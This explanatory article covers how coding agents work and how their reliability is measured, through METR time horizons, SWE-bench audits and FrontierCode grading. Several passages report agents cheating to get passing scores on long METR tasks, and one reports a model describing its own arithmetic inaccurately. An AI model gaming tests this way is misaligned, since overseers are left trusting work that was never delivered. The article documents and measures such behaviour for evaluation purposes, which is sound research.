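# How reliably AI systems write and maintain software, and why it is hard to make them do what engineers intend

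## Software reliability and how coding agents work

Software reliability is the degree to which a program keeps doing what people need, including on unusual inputs and after somebody has changed it. Programs in use need repairs, new features and adjustments to work with other software, all of which engineers call maintenance. People did nearly all of this work by hand until a few years ago, but coding agents now do some of it. A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports that it has finished.

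Engineers keep a project's code in a repository, along with the history of its changes. A patch is a set of edits to that code. To propose a patch, someone submits it as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, either merges it into the main code or asks for changes. Five leading agents opened more than 456,000 pull requests in over 61,000 repositories within six months, according to a count cited in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026).

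A specification states what the software should do. It can be written in words, in formal logic or as tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Specifications nearly always leave out some of what the engineers intend, and many of the failures of coding agents come from these omissions.

### A bug fix, from request to review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also makes a coding agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation page *How the agent loop works* has a short example in which an engineer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file that, judging by its name, checks who is logging in.

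The model receives that request as part of a longer text, called the prompt. The harness, which is the ordinary software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and working loop, adds the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness, Codex, puts before the user's words: general instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call, rules about which folders it may write to, any standing instructions the user keeps on file, and the name of the current folder.

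The model can answer a prompt with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. In the auth.ts example, it first requests a run of the project's tests. The harness runs them, adds the output (three failures) to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. With both files in the prompt, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and this time all three tests pass. Its last reply is a sentence reporting the fix. Because that reply contains no tool request, the harness ends the job and returns control to the engineer.

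The model only produces text. UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* divide each step into three layers: the model chooses an action, the harness checks it against the rules in force, and the operating system carries it out. Nothing changes on disk before the harness acts. Engineers can therefore set a firm limit in the harness by blocking a tool or requiring approval for each use. When the harness refuses an action, the model gets a rejection message. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

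The loop stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more information, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*. Nothing in the loop compares the finished work with what the engineer wanted, so a person has to check it. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills that window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that Claude Code users can lose detailed early instructions this way. For example, the summary may omit an engineer's instruction to leave the payment code alone.

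Suppose each of the three failing tests presents an expired login session and passes only if the program refuses it. A patch that refused every session, expired or not, would make all three pass and lock out every user. Whether anything catches this depends on the other tests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard division into fail-to-pass tests, which fail before a correct patch and pass after it, and pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after. If a pass-to-pass test fails after an agent's patch, it has exposed a regression, meaning that the patch broke something that worked before. But if nobody wrote a test for a valid login, both sets of tests pass even though the patch is wrong. The request didn't mention valid sessions either, because a human colleague would not have needed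 to be told that they should still work.

The engineer, or the agent if the engineer asks, then submits the patch as a pull request. A maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it. Once merged, the patch becomes part of the code that people and agents will change next.

### Four questions about an agent's work

The claim that an agent can fix bugs may mean that it fixed one once, that it does so every time, that a maintainer would accept the fix, or that the program still worked months and many changes later. In practice, an agent can meet one of these standards and fail another, so each needs its own kind of measurement.

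Most benchmarks, the standard task sets researchers use to compare models, first tested whether a model could do a task at all. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems in which a model's code counted as correct if it passed a few tests. *SWE-bench* (2023) moved from single functions to whole repositories, with 2,294 problems drawn from real issues (users' reports of faults and requests for changes) and the matching pull requests in 12 Python projects.

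A single success is weak evidence that an agent can do a task reliably, because a model's output is partly random. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer for a user, describes agents that succeed in one run and fail in the next with the same model and the same task. The effect on a score depends on the scoring rule. Under pass@k, the measure that accompanied HumanEval, a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts passes, while the stricter pass^k requires all k to pass. If an agent succeeds on a task 70% of the time and each run is independent, its chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%, but its chance of five successes is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

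Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they perform on each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then average this over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one with an even chance on every task scores 0, although both succeed half the time overall. An engineer can work with the consistent agent by giving it only the tasks it solves. They also examine whether performance holds up when a request is reworded or a tool times out, whether an agent's stated confidence matches its record, and how much damage its failures do.

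Maintainers have to live with the code they accept, so they judge more than the behaviour that tests check. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review agents' patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They classified their objections by whether the patch did not really solve the problem, broke other code, or was poor code, for instance verbose or out of line with the project's standards. Because maintainers differ in their judgements, METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, for comparison. Tests can also reject sound solutions, because developers often write them to confirm one particular change, and a solution with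 a different design may fail them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this flaw in benchmarks made from open-source projects.

A benchmark that starts every task from code written by human developers doesn't measure how well an agent builds on its own earlier work. Pan and colleagues measure this by running the same later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of the agent's. Any difference in success shows whether the agent's earlier work hurt or helped. Engineers call it technical debt when a change that meets a current need makes later work harder. An agent's technical debt could be code that is awkward to extend, or simply earlier tests that the agent left failing and that nobody asked the next agent to fix.

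### Written code and learned behaviour

A harness is ordinary code that people can read, so when it misbehaves, engineers can find and change the lines responsible. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic's engineers released a change to Claude Code that was supposed to make it cheaper to return to a session after more than an hour away, by discarding the model's older reasoning once. A bug made the harness discard it again on every later round. The model went on editing with no record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug got past human reviewers, automated review and several layers of tests, and took more than a week to find. The engineers fixed it in the April 10 release.

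The model inside the harness is a neural network and has no such lines. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Nobody knows in advance which values will work well. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains that researchers start with random values, then supply a mass of data and a simple objective, which for a language model is to predict the next piece of text. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly towards values that do better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes further stages, in which developers train the model on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. For code, the reward can come from an automatic check.

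This process produces systems that work, often very well, but nobody designed their inner workings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likes his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built. Researchers understand the arithmetic of every unit exactly but cannot explain why the whole system behaves as it does. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* acknowledges that this makes faults hard to diagnose and fix.

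An episode at OpenAI gives an idea of what repair involves. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced two-thirds of the mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for only 2.5% of responses. No programmer had written a rule about goblins, but the reward used to train that personality had tended to give higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread beyond the personality. During training, mentions rose in nearly the same proportion when the Nerdy instructions were absent. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit when it was finished, so the company added an instruction against it to the prompt in Codex.

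The goblin episode illustrates how developers correct learned faults. They change the training conditions and then measure whether the behaviour has gone, sometimes a model generation later. The goblins were harmless and OpenAI found the cause, so the episode does not prove that such faults cannot be corrected.

Anyone can edit the text of a prompt, but its effects depend on the learned network, so engineers can't tell what a line will do just by reading it. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them for two Claude models, and removed the instruction.

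Researchers can inspect and change a model's internal computation to some extent. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers found the internal pattern for "rabbit" while a model was composing a rhyming couplet. When they suppressed it, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. But tracing such a mechanism took hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, and it captured only a fraction of the computation. Asking the model how it works is not a reliable substitute. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but they found that it had used two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit.

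A coding agent can fail because of its written part, the harness, or its learned part, the model, and the user often cannot tell which. Ben Sghaier and colleagues observe that people usually blame the model when their agent gets worse after an update. To separate the two, they ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model on the same 50 tasks. Later releases used far more text and more tool calls. A score therefore measures the model and harness together.

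### What would count as evidence

Much of the argument about coding agents comes down to two claims, that agents can be trusted with software work and that engineers cannot reliably make models do what they intend. Both could be true, because tests, permissions and review might produce dependable software from a model that nobody fully controls. In that case, the trust would be in the model and its checks together, and would not be justified without the checks.

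The case for trusting coding agents would be stronger if the same task succeeded on repeated runs and under different wordings, if maintainers who did not know the author merged agents' patches about as often as people's, and if earlier tests kept passing through a long series of an agent's own changes. Patches that pass their tests but fail review would weaken it, as would code that gets worse as the agent works on it. How reliable an agent must be depends on the damage a failure can do, so a script that renames photographs can tolerate far more errors than an aircraft. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. They point to American aviation, where the regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

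A single failure is weak evidence that AI systems are hard to control, because ordinary software fails too. Much stronger evidence would be a fault that reappeared in use after developers had noticed it and trained against it, or a model breaking an explicit instruction in its prompt. It would be evidence against the claim if developers could specify a behaviour in advance, train a model for it, and find that the model still behaved that way in situations unlike any in its training.

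Some failures are hard to blame on either the engineer or the model. For example, a patch that locks everybody out can satisfy the request as the engineer typed it, and one could fault the engineer for leaving something out or the model for not filling it in. A fair experiment needs a record of what the engineer intended, made before the agent starts and separate from both the request and the tests the agent can see.

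## How often agents complete clearly specified tasks

Coding agents do best when the request includes everything that matters and a program can check whether the result is right. Most published scores come from tasks like these, so they tend to overstate how well agents do everyday work, where requests are vaguer and nobody has written a grading program in advance.

### Measuring difficulty in human working time

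A benchmark score of 60% means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore rated each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR uses these times to calculate an agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is expected to have a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

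The tasks vary widely in length. A person needs about three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, given only examples to show the rules. The goal of one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. A program scores every attempt.

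METR measures the human times by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. People typically make about four attempts at each task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, successes after one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half.

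The agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can use. Reviewers look for runs that got a passing score by cheating and rescore them, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At this point METR has a human time and a success rate for each task, and it fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest:

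p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%.

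The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Each task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

### Reading the curve for Claude Opus 4.6

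Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and for other models from around the same time. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculates by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
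| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

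For Opus 4.6, the curve predicts 50% success on a 12-hour task and 80% on a 70-minute task. The odds of success therefore fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over about 3.4 doublings in task length. This gives a β of about 0.41, which means that the odds fall by roughly a third with each doubling. The curve also predicts about 40% success on a 24-hour task and 90% on a task of about 18 minutes.

An engineer who wants to hand over work without checking it will care more about time horizons at higher success rates, and the choice of rate can change which model looks best. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the confidence intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable.

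Extending the curve to odds of 99 to one means halving the 12 hours about 11 times, which leaves a task of roughly 20 seconds. This illustrates the shape of the curve and is not a measurement of Opus 4.6. METR does not report 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If a mistake in its scoring program made one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

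Another reason to distrust the 20-second figure is that the formula assumes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They fitted a line that could bend to match the results, and it predicted the outcomes of tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did. Their line was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so in METR's suite a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Any extrapolation from hours down to seconds has to cross this range.

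Because of the flat stretch, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The correction changes the figures most for older models, whose horizons fell in that stretch.

### What a 50% chance means for one task

A 50% horizon does not measure how consistent an agent is on each task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes at the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

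In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that when one model attempted the same task repeatedly, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, with the chance of success that the fitted curve predicts from the time humans need for the task, this would happen in only about 60% of cases. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task easy or hard for a particular model.

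Retrying therefore helps less than one would expect from the headline rate. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. GPT-5 could not have done much better than two-thirds on those tasks, because it never solved the other third. It would, however, succeed all five times on at least a third of the tasks, compared with 3% if attempts were independent. An engineer cannot tell from a task's length whether GPT-5 will solve it reliably.

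### Disputes over the human times

A time horizon in hours depends on how long the tasks take people, and many of those times are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's judgement instead. The proportion is much higher among long tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more.

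Discarding people's failed attempts introduces another uncertainty. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer groups of tasks. A task that half of professionals fail is probably harder than the times of those who succeed suggest. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were off in the same direction by the typical difference between two people's times, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

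The same check found the growth rate much more reliable, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, while METR's more recent fit, for models since 2023, gives about 129 days. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because the longest human times would then be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

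Another objection is that METR times people who have never seen the project before, while most professional work draws on knowledge of the code and on earlier conversations. METR accepts that its times probably overstate what an expert who knew the project would need, and suggests thinking of a new employee or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of METR's own internal pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. At that ratio, the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would be between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of a maintainer's work. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the claim that an agent can do "a day and a half of work" would mislead anyone who pictures an experienced member of the team.

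Measured horizons also depend on the evaluation software and the choice of tasks. When METR switched evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Some of that is chance, though o3 and GPT-4o did score significantly better under the old system. The new set of tasks had a larger effect on GPT-5, raising its horizon from 138 minutes to 214.

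### Running out of long tasks

The newest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, which makes their limits hard to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already scored above 16 hours.

Opus 4.6 was close to it, as its interval of 5 to 60 hours shows. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but still treated it as a reason to revise a forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January Cotra had guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March thought this much too conservative. Both reactions are reasonable, because the evidence that Opus 4.6 could do much longer tasks than models of a year earlier is strong, but the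 evidence for any exact number of hours is weak.

Cheating makes long time-horizon measurements even harder to interpret. In METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. The problem was worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Metavert, its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these measurements robust. The 11-hour figure is the most useful to an engineer, because an agent that cheats has not delivered the software. That figure may still understate what the model could do without cheating.

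These limits apply to the measurements and do not suggest that progress has stopped. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR based this judgement mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which had the chance to edit METR's summary. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

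### How two standard benchmarks lost their value

METR writes or commissions many of its tasks. SWE-bench collects its tasks from the history of real projects, which is cheaper. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and tests hidden from the agent grade its patch.

OpenAI knew in 2024 that some of the tasks in SWE-bench were unfair. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then quoted scores on this set when they released new models. Progress had slowed by early 2026, when the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

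OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, to find out whether the failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one task was to make a diagram-drawing tool recognise Python's type hints, and its tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the issue had not mentioned. A patch that solved the problem under another name therefore failed.

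In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task had not requested. For example, one pull request in a mathematics library fixed three separate faults in the same function. The benchmark's description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the full 500. An agent that solved all the tasks except these would score about 84%, not far above the best result at the time. A ceiling in the benchmark may therefore explain much of the apparent slowdown. The other 362 tasks, which this audit did not examine, could contain more flaws.

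These mistakes make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found a problem that makes them look better. The projects and their fixes are public, so both can end up in the data that developers train models on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's identification number.

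The two kinds of error also interact. When tests require a function name or an extra feature that a newcomer would have no reason to think of, a model that has memorized the original fix can still supply it, so a pass is better evidence of memorization than of engineering skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

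OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer, more realistic tasks and showed fewer signs of memorised answers. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, using an automatic filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, while a separate review by five software engineers per task found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

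The audit sorts the flaws into four main types, which push the scores in different directions:

| Flaw | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one solution that the task never specified | Too low, because correct patches fail |
| The task leaves out requirements that the tests enforce | Too low, because the agent cannot reasonably infer them |
| The task points towards the wrong behaviour | Too low, because following the request leads to failure |
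| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Too high, because incomplete patches pass |

Most of these problems lower the score, but that doesn't show that the best model's true ability was above 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken and nobody could pass them, no model could score above 70%. A model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved all the sound ones. Weak tests account for some of these passes. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the figure from the agents' review was 4.1%. The other passes could come from good guesses about unstated requirements or from memory, since OpenAI had found some traces of memorised answers in this benchmark too.

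The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is good evidence of rapid improvement, because both scores include the same flawed tasks. But 80.3% is a poor estimate of how often an agent will correctly fix a new problem. OpenAI has a stake in these comparisons because it competes in them, but the audits rest on concrete faults in the tests that other people can check. Even when the tests are sound, passing them doesn't show that a maintainer would accept the patch.

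### Rebuilding whole programs

Tests written for a single pull request cover only a small part of what a program does. An existing program can provide a much fuller check, because anyone can run it on a chosen input and see the correct output. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, asks agents to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

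This goes well beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's older suite and fits what METR found when it looked at how AI companies used agents internally. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, for instance when rebuilding existing software, making it faster or looking for security holes. They did considerably worse when the work required strategic judgement.

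When checks are easy to run, the agent can notice its own mistakes and keep working until the output is right, and the evaluator can trust the result. When there is a program to copy, somebody has also already decided what the software should do. A team that wants something new has no original to compare it with, so success on MirrorCode is weaker evidence about that kind of project. The comparison also covers only the inputs somebody tries, so it can miss a difference that appears only when a file is empty.

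### Clean tasks and everyday work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks people have concluded far too much from results on tasks with clear answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released for their internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by the forecasts were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the method gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

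Part of this gap comes from how Naam estimated the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style hours. METR had not measured a horizon that long for any model, and the longest 80% horizon in its data file was 3.1 hours. But a gap remains without the conversion. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, had an 80% horizon of 54 minutes on METR's tasks, more than four times the 12 minutes from inside the company.

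Naam discusses the objection that the companies' data may include requests nobody could have fulfilled, which would make the internal horizons too short, especially at an 80% success rate. Maintainers were much faster than contractors in METR's own experiment, so the companies and METR may also be counting human time differently.

Even so, METR's earlier results are consistent with Naam's. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether a mistake could use up a limited resource. Among tasks of equal length, the models, all from 2025 or earlier, did worse on the messier ones. In failed runs, the researchers saw agents struggle when they couldn't tell whether they were making progress or had to find information that the task did not supply. The models' success was improving at a similar rate on messy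 and clean tasks. Still, the results suggest that a horizon measured on clean tasks will overstate what agents can do in most of an ordinary software team's work.

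## What requests leave unsaid and whether agents infer it

People who ask for a change to a program describe the part they are thinking about and take the rest for granted. They could not write everything down, because a specification precise enough to define what the program does with every possible input would itself be a program.

Benchmark designers usually specify tasks more fully than most people do at work. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reprints part of a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent has to write a faster version of a Python library for comparing networks. The designers state that the number 1 and the value True count as equal, list features the agent can leave out, and set a target of 5,000 times the original speed. According to Cognition, models have become very good at following instructions like these but struggle to infer what a user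 wants and to respect unstated constraints.

### A bug in two places

Suppose the owner of an online shop writes to a coding agent: "Customers who paste in a discount code with a space at the end get an 'invalid code' message at checkout. Please fix." The checkout software compares the entered text with the stored discount code character by character, so the extra space makes them differ. Staff also take orders by phone, and the software for phone orders makes the same comparison, so it has the same bug. The project already has a small function, clean_code, that removes stray spaces, and the page where staff create discount codes uses it.

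The quickest patch adds a line to the checkout code to strip the space. This does what the owner asked and would pass a test of the checkout. But phone orders would still fail, and the shop would have two pieces of code doing the same job, so someone could later change one and forget the other. A better patch calls clean_code in both places.

| What the owner wants | Where an agent could find it |
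|---|---|
| The checkout accepts a code with a space at the end | In the request |
| Phone orders accept it too | In the phone-order code, which has the same comparison |
| The fix uses clean_code | In the function itself and the page that already calls it |
| Both places still refuse a wrong code | In how the program behaves now |
| New tests cover the fix | In the project's guidelines and existing tests |
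| Codes typed in small letters should stay invalid | Only the owner knows |
| The phone-order screen will disappear next month | Only the owner knows |

A careful agent can find everything in the middle rows by searching the repository, but it can't learn what is in the last two unless somebody has written it down where the agent can read it. The last row matters because it would make half of the better patch a waste of time.

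Cognition uses the term "thoroughness" for correctness requirements that the user has not stated but an agent can be expected to infer from the instructions and existing code. Its first example is a bug that also exists in a sibling code path, as it does here. An agent can also infer too much. If it took the discount bug as a reason to rewrite the whole payment system, the maintainer would have far more to review and would probably reject the patch. Some maintainers might object even to the phone-order fix, because they prefer a separate pull request for each part of a program. The agent has to judge how broad a fix the maintainers of this particular project would want.

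### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode is meant to measure that judgement. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which Cognition released in June with 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent also gets the project's general rules on testing and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as an outside contributor would.

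For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed any of them. Such a patch scores zero; otherwise, the score is the total weight of the criteria the patch meets.

Ordinary tests check some of the criteria. Other criteria limit which files the agent may touch or how many lines it may add, and a language model judges matters such as readability. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there has not detected the bug. SWE-bench Verified rejected good patches over a function's name. A language model can avoid this by adapting the tests to the names the agent chose.

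A maintainer might grade the discount-code patch like this, with invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout accepts a code with a space at the end | 30 | Yes |
| Phone orders accept it too | 30 | Yes |
| Both places still refuse a wrong code | 10 | Yes |
| The fix uses clean_code | 20 | No |
| The new tests are easy to read | 10 | No |

The agent attempts the task five times. The first patch meets every criterion and scores 100. The second fixes both places but with its own space-stripping code, so it scores 80. The third and fourth call clean_code and have readable tests, but they fix only the checkout. They meet criteria worth 70 points but score zero, because fixing phone orders is a blocker criterion. The fifth fixes both places with its own code and has confusing tests, so it scores 70. The agent's result is the average, (100 + 80 + 0 + 0 + 70) /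 5 = 50. Without the blocker rule, the average would have been 78.

Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker, which is 60% in this example. The average score cannot exceed the pass rate, because a passing patch earns at most 100 points and a failing one earns nothing. An agent that scores 45% therefore cleared every blocker in at least 45% of its attempts.

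Maintainers can block a change over something that no user would notice. One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, is to write a function named LOG_WARNING and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same output. The text on the screen was the same either way, but if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there.

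Lu and colleagues present this as a failure of quality. Some engineers would call a zero harsh, since a reviewer could point out the problem in one sentence and a patch that did nothing would get the same score. A maintainer would reply that the function exists to give the project one place to change, and the patch partly defeats that purpose. The score reflects whether the maintainer would merge the patch as it stands, but it is a poor measure of how much work the patch would save.

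### Scores on the first and second generations

Cognition published version 2.0 on 27 October 2026, with results for eight models on both the new test and version 1.1:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
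| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The scores fell because the test became harder. Tasks in version 2.0 have 43% more blockers, with more weight on thoroughness. The reference solutions, which show one acceptable way to do each task, change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code.

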